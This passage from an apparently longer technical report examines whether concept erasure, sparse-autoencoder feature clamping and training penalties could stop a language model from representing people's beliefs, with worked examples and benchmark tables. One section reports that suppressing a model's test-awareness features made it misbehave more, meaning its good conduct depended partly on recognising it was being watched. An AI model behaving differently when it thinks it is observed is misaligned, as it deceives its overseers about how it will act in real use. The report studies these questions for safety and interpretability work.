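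### Erasing Anna's belief

A small calculation shows what LEACE would do to a belief. The key's first location *L*₀ and current location *L*₁ are each +1 for the drawer or −1 for the jar, and *S* is 1 if Anna was watching and 0 if she wasn't. All eight combinations are equally likely, so the key moves in half of them. Suppose the network's activation is (*L*₀, *L*₁, *S*), which contains the premises but no separate record of the belief.

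Anna's belief *B* has a covariance of ½ with *L*₀, ½ with *L*₁ and 0 with *S*. LEACE therefore removes the sum *L*₀ + *L*₁. It keeps *S* and the difference *d* = *L*₀ − *L*₁:

| What happens | *L*₀ | *L*₁ | *S* | Belief *B* | *d* | sign(*d*) × (1 − 2*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key stays in the drawer | +1 | +1 | 0 or 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Key stays in the jar | −1 | −1 | 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
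| Drawer to jar, unseen | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Drawer to jar, seen | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Jar to drawer, unseen | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Jar to drawer, seen | −1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The average of *d* is 0 for both beliefs, and the average of *S* is ½ for both. A linear probe trained on log loss (cross-entropy) can therefore do no better than always giving each belief a probability of ½. But the formula in the last column matches Anna's belief whenever the key moved. A non-linear probe that used this formula, and guessed when *d* was 0, would be right 75% of the time.

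A logistic probe on the original activations would also score 75%, but it would get different stories right. It would be correct whenever the key stayed put and at chance whenever the key moved. So the erasure removes the network's information about a key that nobody touched, which a ban should allow, and keeps everything needed to work out a false belief.

Even the linear guarantee is limited, because it covers loss but not accuracy. Someone could set a linear threshold by hand that gives "jar" when *d*/2 + *S* is above 1.5 and "drawer" otherwise, and this rule would be right in 62.5% of cases. Training on log loss wouldn't find it, because its confident mistakes would add more to the loss than its correct answers would take away.

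Much of the damage comes from the choice of stories. Suppose the inspector uses only stories in which the key moves, with Anna watching in half of them. Her belief has no covariance with any of the three premises, so LEACE does not change them. If the network has also computed the belief and stored it as a fourth number, LEACE deletes only that number. With the original eight stories, LEACE would also change *L*₀ to *L*₀ − *B*/2. This has four possible values, ½, −½, 1½ and −1½, and a non-linear reader can recover the belief from any of them.

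At least in this toy network, LEACE with balanced stories removes the belief and keeps the physical facts, which is nearly what a ban would require. But later layers can recompute the belief from those facts, and a trained network may well have the components to do so. The mid-layer heads that Sahin and colleagues identified respond when a belief has diverged from reality, and *d* and *S* are enough to compute that signal.

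### Erasing at every layer

One way to counter later layers recomputing an erased property is to erase it again at each layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. The procedure fits LEACE to the first layer's activations, applies the edit, runs the next layer on the result, and repeats this through the last layer. Fitting every edit to the unedited model and then applying them together could fail, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

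They tested scrubbing on part-of-speech information in LLaMA and Pythia models. The figures are the bits each model needed to predict one byte of text, so lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Random directions erased | LEACE at every layer | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
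| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

An older linear method did more damage in every model, raising LLaMA 7B's figure to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on parts of speech, and the random control supports this conclusion. But after scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of word frequencies would, so it had probably lost more than its grammar. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments that erase much narrower concepts and test whether behaviour changes as expected. An experiment on beliefs could do both.

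Scrubbing might have to remove Anna's belief repeatedly. Whenever a layer combines *d* and *S* and adds the belief to the residual stream, the next edit removes whatever part of it a linear probe could read. In these experiments, the edits applied to the input of each layer, so the last layer could still have worked out the belief and passed it straight to the output. An inspector would also need to edit the last layer's output and check that the earlier edits hadn't left the belief in non-linear form.

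### Erasing against non-linear readers

Early non-linear erasers used kernels. They represent an activation by many functions of its numbers, such as their products, and then perform linear erasure on those functions. In Anna's case, including the single product *dS* would be enough to remove what LEACE missed, because *B* = *d*/2 − *dS* whenever the key has moved. But Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that these methods guard only against linear readers of the chosen functions. A reader that combines those functions non-linearly may still recover the erased information.

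Newer methods try to make the whole distribution of activations, and not just its average, the same for every value of the property. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which projects the activations onto fewer dimensions, using the projection that minimises a measure of distance between the distributions. This distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. Keeping fewer dimensions erases more of the property but also more of the other information in the activations. LEOPARD works better when LEACE is run first, because matching whole distributions tends to leave some of the linear signal behind.

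Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to make the activations statistically independent of the property. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), checking whether any smooth function of the activations correlates with some function of the property. Between rounds, the method rearranges the activations to keep other useful information easy to read.

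*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler design, a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns the activation *x* into an erased version *z*, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from *z* and the property *c*. Since the decoder receives *c* separately, *z* doesn't need to contain it, and an added HSIC penalty trains the encoder to remove it.

The usual test for these methods is Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. The researchers erase gender from BERT's activations, then train new non-linear probes to predict gender and profession:

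| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM, an earlier method | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
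| Obliviator, given the profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Always guessing the more common gender scores 53.5% in Saillenfest and Lemberger's version of the data. Each group trained its own probes, so small differences between their results mean little. But the autoencoder's lead over Obliviator is large, and it held in bigger models. In DeepSeek-7B, when gender accuracy was around 57%, the autoencoder kept 76.3% accuracy on professions, compared with roughly 50% to 70% for Obliviator.

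The ranking also depends on the property being erased. On tweets labelled by dialect and sentiment, LEOPARD cut dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. KRaM removed more dialect information and preserved more sentiment information, with accuracies of 53.7% and 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to LEOPARD's linear projection, which has to discard many dimensions to remove a property that the network encodes non-linearly.

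*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) contains the broadest comparison. Its method trains a non-linear probe and moves each activation a small step in the direction that weakens the probe's signal. It repeats this many times, with a new probe every eight rounds. It allows steps only in directions in which similar, unedited activations vary, on the theory that other steps would push the activation into a region the model does not normally use. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second edit that evens out differences in variance.

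They tested 13 language models on three properties, and limited how far each method could reduce accuracy on a related property, such as profession when the target was gender. Leakage is the number of points by which a new probe beat always guessing the most common label:

| Method | Leakage, at most 1 point of damage | Leakage, at most 3 points of damage | At chance, at most 3 points of damage |
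|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 settings |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

When Avitan and colleagues removed the restriction on directions, leakage rose to between 6 and 10 points, and fewer settings stayed within the damage limits. Leakage was over 18 points with LEACE, which erases linear information perfectly but leaves information that a non-linear reader can recover.

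One of the three properties was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is the closest any of these tests comes to a mental state. Avitan and colleagues describe it as already solved by linear methods. That seems overstated, since LEACE reached chance in only five of the 39 settings, and so in at most five of the 13 models for sycophancy. Sycophancy is also a property of an answer, so erasing it needn't remove the model's representation of what the user believes.

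### Why passing the probes is not a guarantee

When a new probe fails, it shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training, found nothing. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results. Their probe had one hidden layer of 128 units. They also picked the step of each erasure run with the lowest leakage on the test data. With 2,400 test examples, chance variation is about 1 point, and they counted a setting as "at chance" if it came within half a point, so some of the zeros are probably luck.

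Earlier erasers have repeatedly left behind information that probes could recover. When Akbari and colleagues tested the best of them with several non-linear probes, accuracy was 8 to 14 points above chance. They reported that Obliviator reduced accuracy to chance. Avitan and colleagues then found that Obliviator did not bring accuracy on gender down to chance in any of their 13 models, even when they allowed 5 points of damage, though this limit may have stopped Obliviator early.

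Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly and *z* is fully independent of the property, then *z* contains nothing about the property and everything else about the activation. In practice these conditions are only approximated, and the proof doesn't show that training will meet them. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the erased property, which the paper calls idealised.

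Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can make a property undetectable to every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless whoever makes the edit knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could store the property in encrypted form, and erasing it might then be as hard as breaking the encryption.

A ban's success depends on whether the rest of the network can still extract the mental-state information. The network may be worse at this than a probe, because its weights are fixed and can't adapt to the edited activations, or much better, because it has many layers and has already learned to infer beliefs. The non-linear erasure tests don't measure this, since they feed the edited activations to separate classifiers. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may not have the right number of dimensions to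 go back into the model.

Simai and colleagues put edited activations back into a language model, but to make its text less toxic rather than to erase information. They found that replacing the whole activation at every word can let small reconstruction errors build up, so they added only the difference between two decoded versions. Speed is another obstacle to making these edits while a model is running. LEACE is a single fixed calculation, while MANCE must search for similar activations at every step and took about eight minutes on the gender data.

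### What perfect erasure would cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much a perfect eraser could keep. Let *X* be the original activation, *Z* the erased one and *C* the property. Perfect erasure means that *Z* and *C* share no information, or *I*(*Z*; *C*) = 0. In that case,

*I*(*Z*; *X*) ≤ *H*(*X* | *C*)

The left side is how much information about the original activation survives, in bits. The right side is how many bits of uncertainty about the activation remain for someone who knows the property. The proof assumes a finite number of possible activations, each with one value of the property, as in Anna's eight stories.

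Eight equally likely stories amount to 3 bits, and Anna's belief accounts for 1 of them, so a perfect eraser, which leaves no information about her belief, can keep at most 2. It can reach that limit by keeping whether the key moved and whether Anna was watching. But it can't keep the key's real location, because Anna is right in six of the eight stories and the location is therefore a clue to what she believes. LEACE kept 2.5 bits and leaked half a bit about the belief, the least any eraser could leak while keeping that much.

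Balancing the stories helps less here than it did before. If the key always moves, the activation holds 2 bits and a perfect eraser can keep only 1. It could keep either the key's location or whether Anna saw the move, but not both, because together they imply her belief. Perfect erasure therefore treats the facts that imply her belief as if they were the belief. A ban that lets an AI know physical facts about keys and lines of sight can't require perfect erasure. It has to forbid combining those facts, and checking the information in one layer's activations can't establish whether the network combines them.

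An inspector can at least measure the collateral damage. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, define the interference between two properties as the share of one that becomes unreadable after LEACE erases the other:

interference = 1 − (score after erasure / score before erasure)

The score measures how much a probe improves on a constant guess. In the eight stories, a linear probe can explain all the variation in the key's current location before LEACE erases Anna's belief. It can explain half afterwards, so the interference is 0.5. Pont and Garth also tried separating the unwanted property from the useful ones before erasing it. This raised accuracy for the worst-affected group by about 22 points on average, while leakage stayed similar.

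For beliefs, though, much of the overlap comes from the world rather than the network, because people are usually right about everyday facts, such as where their keys are. As Akbari and colleagues increased the correlation between dialect and sentiment in tweet data, erasing dialect reduced accuracy on sentiment by larger amounts. Ordinary text would pose the same problem for a belief eraser, because most beliefs in it are true.

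### Why a belief is harder to erase than gender

In Bias in Bios, each text has one subject, whose gender has one of two values and stays the same throughout. Beliefs, however, can differ between people in the same text. Anna may think the key is in the drawer while Ben knows it is in the jar, and the same activation may carry both beliefs. An eraser trained on the main character's beliefs could leave everyone else's untouched. Steele and colleagues also found that the network uses the same slot for beliefs and plain facts, so emptying the slot to remove believed locations would erase facts too.

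The right label for a belief can also change as a story goes on. Anna's belief about where the key is becomes false when Ben moves it. Belrose and colleagues could label parts of speech by running an automatic tagger over about four million tokens. An equivalent tagger for beliefs would have to track what every character thinks at every word, so it would itself be a theory-of-mind system.

The possible contents of a belief are endless too. An eraser fitted to drawers and jars removes the direction that separates those two places, but it might do nothing when Anna hides the key in a cupboard. It is also unclear what a successful edit would leave in the belief's place. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models' behaviour, uses LEACE only on medical symptoms, which can be absent. It calls erasure ill-defined for properties such as gender and occupation, which change from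 one value to another. LEACE's proof doesn't require a property that can be absent, but the objection matters for a ban because an activation midway between "Anna thinks drawer" and "Anna thinks jar" doesn't mean "Anna has no opinion". A model given such an activation might guess, default to the real location or produce nonsense.

The closest experiments on mental states steer models rather than erase information from their activations. Zhu and colleagues shifted belief directions in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), mostly to improve models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), Chulo and Joshi steered Gemma-3-4B in a similar way and raised its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. They also ran probes for 45 "cognitive actions" and found that steering strengthened the signals for perceiving and valuing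 emotions and weakened those for questioning. They conclude that the improvement comes from emotional processing, but the emotional signals could have risen as a side effect of steering. A fairer test would be to erase those signals while steering and check whether the improvement disappears.

A first erasure experiment on beliefs wouldn't be hard to run on an open model. Researchers could fit LEACE to balanced versions of Anna's story, holding back new names and hiding places for testing, and apply it at every layer from the question onwards. They would then run the selectivity test on the matched items about beliefs, photographs and copied variables, erasing an equal number of random dimensions as the control.

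## Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers must choose a property and label examples of it before LEACE or a similar eraser can remove it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. If some features represented what people believe, an inspector could switch those off while the model runs and leave the rest alone.

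### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, usually the residual stream. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature activations *z*, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *b*_dec + Σ *z*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training sets the weights *W*_enc, the constants *b*_enc and *b*_dec, and the directions *d*ᵢ. The function σ sets negative values to zero or, in some versions, all values below a learned threshold. The direction *d*ᵢ is what feature *i* adds to the activation when it is active. Training minimises

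‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the active features)

so the SAE has to rebuild the activation accurately while using few features. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a typical SAE turns 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 features, of which perhaps 60 to 140 are active at any one token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The usual doubts about probes therefore apply to it, and somebody still has to supply the labels afterwards.

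### Choosing features for Anna's belief

It isn't obvious what a belief feature would be. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some features may correspond to concepts, some to whole propositions and some to attitudes, such as the model's own goals or uncertainty. In Anna's case, one feature might respond to the concept of belief, and so to the word "thinks", while another might represent the proposition that the key is in the drawer, whoever believes it. Clamping either would damage abilities that a ban should allow. The target is the representation that Anna believes the key is in the drawer, which may be a combination of features.

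An inspector would first look for candidate features to switch off by comparing activations on matched stories. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by how much more often they activate on task prompts than on neutral prompts, and keeps the top 300. In Anna's case, the task prompts would be false-belief stories, and the neutral prompts would include stories where her beliefs are true and the story about the outdated photograph. The inspector would then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and discard features that respond to the word "thinks" or to Anna's name.

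The remaining features may still have no effect on the model's output. *Look Before You Steer* therefore clamps each one and drops it if the output probabilities shift by less than 0.01 in total. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that a similar filter made steering more successful, because some features mainly detect patterns in the input and have little effect on the output. But such a filter favours features that directly raise the probability of an answer word such as "drawer". This matters for a ban because the filter may discard earlier features that help the model infer what Anna missed.

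Selecting only the highest-scoring features is also a mistake, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). Features whose directions closely resembled a probe's direction steered the model about as well as the top-ranked ones, so an inspector who switched off only the top-ranked features would leave close substitutes active.

### The clamping procedure

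Clamping fixes a feature *f* at a chosen value α, whatever the input:

1. Encode the activation *x*, decode it, and save the reconstruction error *e* = *x* − *x̂*.
2. Replace *z*_f with α and leave every other feature activation as it was.
3. Decode the edited list, add *e* back, and pass the result to the next layer.

Everything that the edit didn't touch cancels out, which leaves

*x*′ = *x* + (α − *z*_f) *d*_f

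If the feature's activation is 3, clamping it to 0 subtracts 3*d*_f from the network's activation, and clamping it to −20 subtracts 23*d*_f. Without the third step, the rest of the network would receive an approximation in place of the real activation, and any drop in performance might come from the approximation. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, instead leave the error out of both runs and compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one.

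### Emotions as the nearest test case

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that clamps features for what a character believes or intends. The closest work concerns emotions, another of the seven ATOMS categories. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) tested seven open models on 9,870 texts, each labelled with the emotion its writer reported feeling. The models had to choose among anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust.

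For each emotion, the researchers kept features that were active in at least 1% of the texts and were among the most active tenth for that emotion. They zeroed each feature separately and measured the change in the emotion's logit. They then checked whether its effect was specific. If *w*_e is a feature's effect on emotion *e*, its share is *p*_e = |*w*_e| / Σ|*w*|, and the normalised entropy over *k* emotions is

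*H* = −Σ *p*_e ln *p*_e / ln *k*

*H* is 0 for a feature that affects only one emotion and 1 for a feature that affects all of them equally. Shu and colleagues kept the low-entropy group, an average of 251 features per model. The same formula would work on Anna's test set, with tasks in place of emotions. A feature that shifts the answer by 4 logits on the belief task and by 0.5 on each of the photograph and code tasks has an entropy of 0.58. A feature that shifts all three equally has an entropy of 1, and clamping it would damage performance on every task.

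Next, they zeroed all the features selected for an emotion in one layer and counted how many correct answers changed. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20% of these answers, while zeroing those in the final layers changed up to about 80%. Across the models, fear was the easiest emotion to disrupt and disgust the hardest.

The 80% figure may overstate control over the mental-state inference, because the last layers are also where the model prepares its answer. A feature there might only raise the score of the word "fear", and removing it would change the answer even if the model had correctly inferred that the writer was afraid. The lower figure for early features may be closer to what a ban could achieve by disrupting the inference itself. An inspector could check by showing the model a frightened writer's text and asking what the writer would do next,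 without asking it to name the emotion.

The emotions also shared features, and disgust and anger overlapped most. On average, 12% of the features selected for either emotion were selected for both. The two sets tended to be active on the same texts (*r* = .48), and copying disgust features into another text often made the model answer "anger". Part of the overlap may arise because someone who reports disgust may also be angry. Disgust itself sometimes split into revulsion at contamination and revulsion at people's behaviour. A ban on one mental state could therefore affect related states and miss some forms of the banned one.

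Suppressing features in one layer also affects features in later layers. After zeroing one layer's features, Shu and colleagues restored the selected features in the next layer that had any. This recovered 73% to 105% of the lost logit for fear but only 51% to 75% for disgust. So most of the signal for fear passes from one selected set to the next, while some of the signal for disgust seems to reach the answer by other routes.

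### Clamping as a way to unlearn biology

Most evidence on whether clamping can remove an ability comes from dangerous biology, and it applies to beliefs only by analogy. The usual test, WMDP-Bio, uses 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made the first serious attempt in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. One of their features responded to text about evolution and natural selection. Clamping it to zero had almost no effect on a question about drug resistance in bats, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to around −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with equal confidence.

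The need for negative values complicates a ban. Setting a feature to zero removes it, but setting it to −20 adds a large push in the opposite direction, which the network may never produce on its own. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the chosen features' directions with random ones, unlearning became much weaker in one model but no weaker in another. In the second model, the clamp may have worked mainly by disrupting the network whenever the text involved biology. Clamping several features had side effects at least as large as those of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which retrains the weights so that the model's activations on dangerous text become meaningless.

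Two studies in 2025 got better results by making the clamp conditional. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions. "Clamp Prime" fixes a biology feature at −300 only when its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero, since features often have tiny activations that mean little. When a biology feature exceeds a threshold, "Refusal Clamp" instead fixes a different feature, which an automatic labeller had linked to refusal, at −500.

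Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which first decides whether a whole text is about the forbidden subject. It computes the share of tokens on which any chosen feature is active:

ρ = (tokens with a chosen feature active) / (all tokens)

DSG clamps all the chosen features to a large negative value at every token, but only if ρ is higher than it is for 95% of ordinary texts.

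| Method | Dangerous biology (lower is better) | General knowledge (higher is better) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% | Khoriaty and colleagues |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | Khoriaty and colleagues |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | Khoriaty and colleagues |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | Khoriaty and colleagues |
| No edit | 100% | 100% | Muhamed and colleagues |
| Clamping as in Farrell and colleagues | 59.2% | 99.0% | Muhamed and colleagues |
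| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | Muhamed and colleagues |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% | Muhamed and colleagues |

Random guessing scores 25%. The two groups' figures aren't comparable, because Muhamed and colleagues used only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options. They also required each method to keep at least 99% of the model's general knowledge, which limited how strongly they could apply RMU.

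DSG also did well on a harder test, which was to make a model forget the Harry Potter books while keeping what it had learned from a fan wiki about them. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell by 94.7%, and its score on the wiki rose by 5.2%. This is a more encouraging analogy for a ban than the biology test, because beliefs about a key and facts about the same key are also closely related.

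However, a low score doesn't establish that a model has merely lost knowledge. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked their best clamped model with text designed to extract dangerous answers, it produced gibberish. That is a reasonable result for a weapons question, but a model that produced gibberish about Anna would count as "general damage" in the selectivity test.

DSG's trigger would also be difficult to adapt. A text about viruses mentions biology throughout, but Anna's belief may matter only at the end of her story. If the story has 60 tokens and the belief features are active on the last three, ρ is 5%. An inspector could include features that respond to people in general, but these would also be active in a biography or a bus timetable with drivers' names. The threshold is also set so that 5% of ordinary texts activate the trigger. If 1% of prompts involved banned modelling and the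 trigger caught them all, only 17% of its interventions would be justified.

### Simpler methods that do as well or better

Many researchers became much less optimistic about SAEs in 2025, largely because of *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers 500 concepts in two Gemma models. In the detection test, each method had to distinguish text that contained a concept from text that didn't. In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers, and a language model gave each answer a single score from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency combined.

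| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts alone | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |

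Detection scores differ most between SAE features chosen by their automatic labels and those chosen using labelled examples, which suggests that many automatic labels were poor. However, labelled examples raised the SAE's score only to the level of a classifier that counted words, so even the best detection scores in this benchmark depend heavily on vocabulary. An inspector who has labelled examples of beliefs could train a probe on them directly and would probably detect beliefs at least as well.

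Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar negative result in March 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task closer to mental states. Ordinary linear probes outperformed SAE-based ones, especially on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data, and the team gave SAE research lower priority afterwards.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in 2026. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. On several of the forums, steering then scored about the same as the benchmark's figure for LoRA, but still below prompting. Their results show that AxBench underrated SAEs, but their method relies on human labels, and Stack Exchange has no tags for false beliefs such as Anna's belief that the key is in the drawer.

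These steering scores measure how well a method adds a concept, but a ban requires removing one. For removal, a more worrying result comes from Korznikov and others, cited by Hoang and colleagues. SAEs with parts frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones at editing models' behaviour. Anyone who reports success with belief features should therefore repeat the experiment with a random dictionary.

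SAEs still have one clear advantage over probes because they can find features nobody thought to look for. Muhamed and colleagues chose features by searching written descriptions of them for "biology", without any forget set, and still did better than RMU. An inspector could start by searching the descriptions for "mistaken" or "unaware".

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Developers have already suppressed one kind of representation that relates to people, though for a different purpose. As described in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic tried to find out whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised safety tests as tests. It found internal representations connected with fake or artificial scenarios, some of them SAE features, and suppressed them while the model took the tests again. In some cases, the model misbehaved more often.

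This experiment is the nearest practical precedent for a ban on modelling overseers, since it took place inside a leading commercial model and changed behaviour that mattered. The resemblance is only loose, because a model can recognise a test without modelling the tester. Anthropic also needed the suppression only for an experiment, to see how the model might behave when it took a situation to be real. A ban would have to keep the features suppressed during ordinary use, where the side effects would affect users.

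Suppressing a representation can also make a model behave worse. This happened in some tests because the model's good behaviour had partly depended on that representation, as refusals did in the experiment by Holmov and colleagues.

### Where clamping goes wrong

Features often split as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one feature for mistaken people, while a larger one might have separate features for people who missed an event, people who were lied to and people who misremember. Clamping only the feature for people who missed an event would leave the model able to represent someone who was lied to. Features can also absorb one another. Because training penalises active features, an SAE can build the general direction into a specific feature, such as "someone looks in the wrong place", and leave the general feature inactive whenever the specific one is active. The general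 feature would then look like a good target because it would respond to mistaken people in most texts, but it would be inactive in the stories where Anna searches for her key.

A larger dictionary isn't always worse. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught four small models about invented authors and then suppressed the features most specific to one author. They divided the rise in loss on that author by the rise in loss on the others:

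| Model | 4,000 features | 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

A score of 1 means equal harm to both sets of authors. The researchers attribute the gains to features that separate the authors better. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between the two sets of features fell from 90% to 47% of the features most relevant to the edit. But their procedure replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction and doesn't add the reconstruction error back. A small dictionary usually reconstructs less accurately, which harms both sets of authors and pulls the score towards 1. Some of the gains could therefore come from better reconstruction.

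Adding the error back may restore part of the banned information. Suppose a probe's score for "Anna thinks the key is in the drawer" is 5, with the chosen features contributing 3 and the error 2. Clamping the features to zero leaves a score of 2, and later layers may still be able to use the remaining information. Clamping them to a negative value could cancel the remaining 2, but the same value would overshoot in a story where the error contributed nothing. Clamping offers no guarantee like LEACE's, so the inspector should train a new probe on the edited activations and another on the error alone.

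The hardest problem for a ban on beliefs is probably that other tasks may use the same features. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as facts about Paris, from "pointer-like" ones that help to carry out an operation on whatever the text supplies. They looked for pointer-like features in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in a list, applying a made-up rule and translating. Most features served one task, but a few recurred in several. Tracking Anna's belief about the key's location looks pointer-like, since the answer is whatever place the story names, and the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced fit that description. Clamping the features involved might therefore damage copying and rule-following, much as removing the divergence heads might damage the model's handling of code.

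When Hoang and colleagues removed the same pointer-like feature in different contexts, the model's scores usually moved in different directions. That makes sense for a feature that helps to copy "drawer" in one story and "jar" in another, but it makes a strong negative clamp hard to justify. Setting the feature to zero only removes its contribution, whereas setting it to −300 adds a new influence whose effect on the answer will vary from story to story.

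Stronger clamps generally do more damage. In AxBench, every increase in steering strength made the models worse at following instructions. Muhamed and colleagues turned off DSG's trigger, so that the clamp applied to every input, and found that clamp values beyond −100 removed the biology knowledge but also lowered general knowledge. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it makes a model less useful in production.

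Suppressing features can also do damage that an accuracy score would miss. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed three features in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model while it worked on mathematics problems. The model stopped formatting its formulas and final answers properly, and suppressing one of the features made its chains of thought longer and more repetitive. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the features that were most active overall, so it isn't surprising that suppressing them affected several aspects of the output. Features that respond to people may be just as active in ordinary conversation, where nearly every sentence involves what somebody wants or knows.

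## Penalising mental-state representations during training

Erasure and clamping leave the weights unchanged. A penalty during training changes them, with the aim that the network stops producing the representation at all. The developer adds a term to the loss that grows when a detector finds what the ban forbids:

*L* = *L*_task + λ · E[*d*(*h*)]

*L*_task is the ordinary loss for predicting text, *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *d*(*h*) is the detector's score, and E is the average over the training text. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the task loss is 2.0, the average score is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, the total loss is 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3. The gradient runs backwards through the detector into the network's weights, so training makes whatever small changes lower the score fastest, whether or not they remove the belief representation.

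Most of the experiments below penalised toxicity, harmful answers or lying, so they bear on a ban only by analogy.

### Choosing a score

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used the simplest version, in which *d*(*h*) is the probability a fixed linear probe gives that the text is toxic. This works for toxicity because developers want that probability to be low.

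A belief probe gives the probability that Anna thinks the key is in the drawer. Penalising that probability would train the network to represent her as thinking the key is in the jar, which is still a belief. One alternative is to penalise the square of the probe's reading, (*w* · *h*)², which is zero only when the activation favours neither location. Another is to use a detector that separates text involving mind-modelling from other text, but the penalty would then also target any surface cue in the detector's training data. If the detector responds to the word "thinks", the penalty will train the network to stop representing that word.

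### The basic failure in two dimensions

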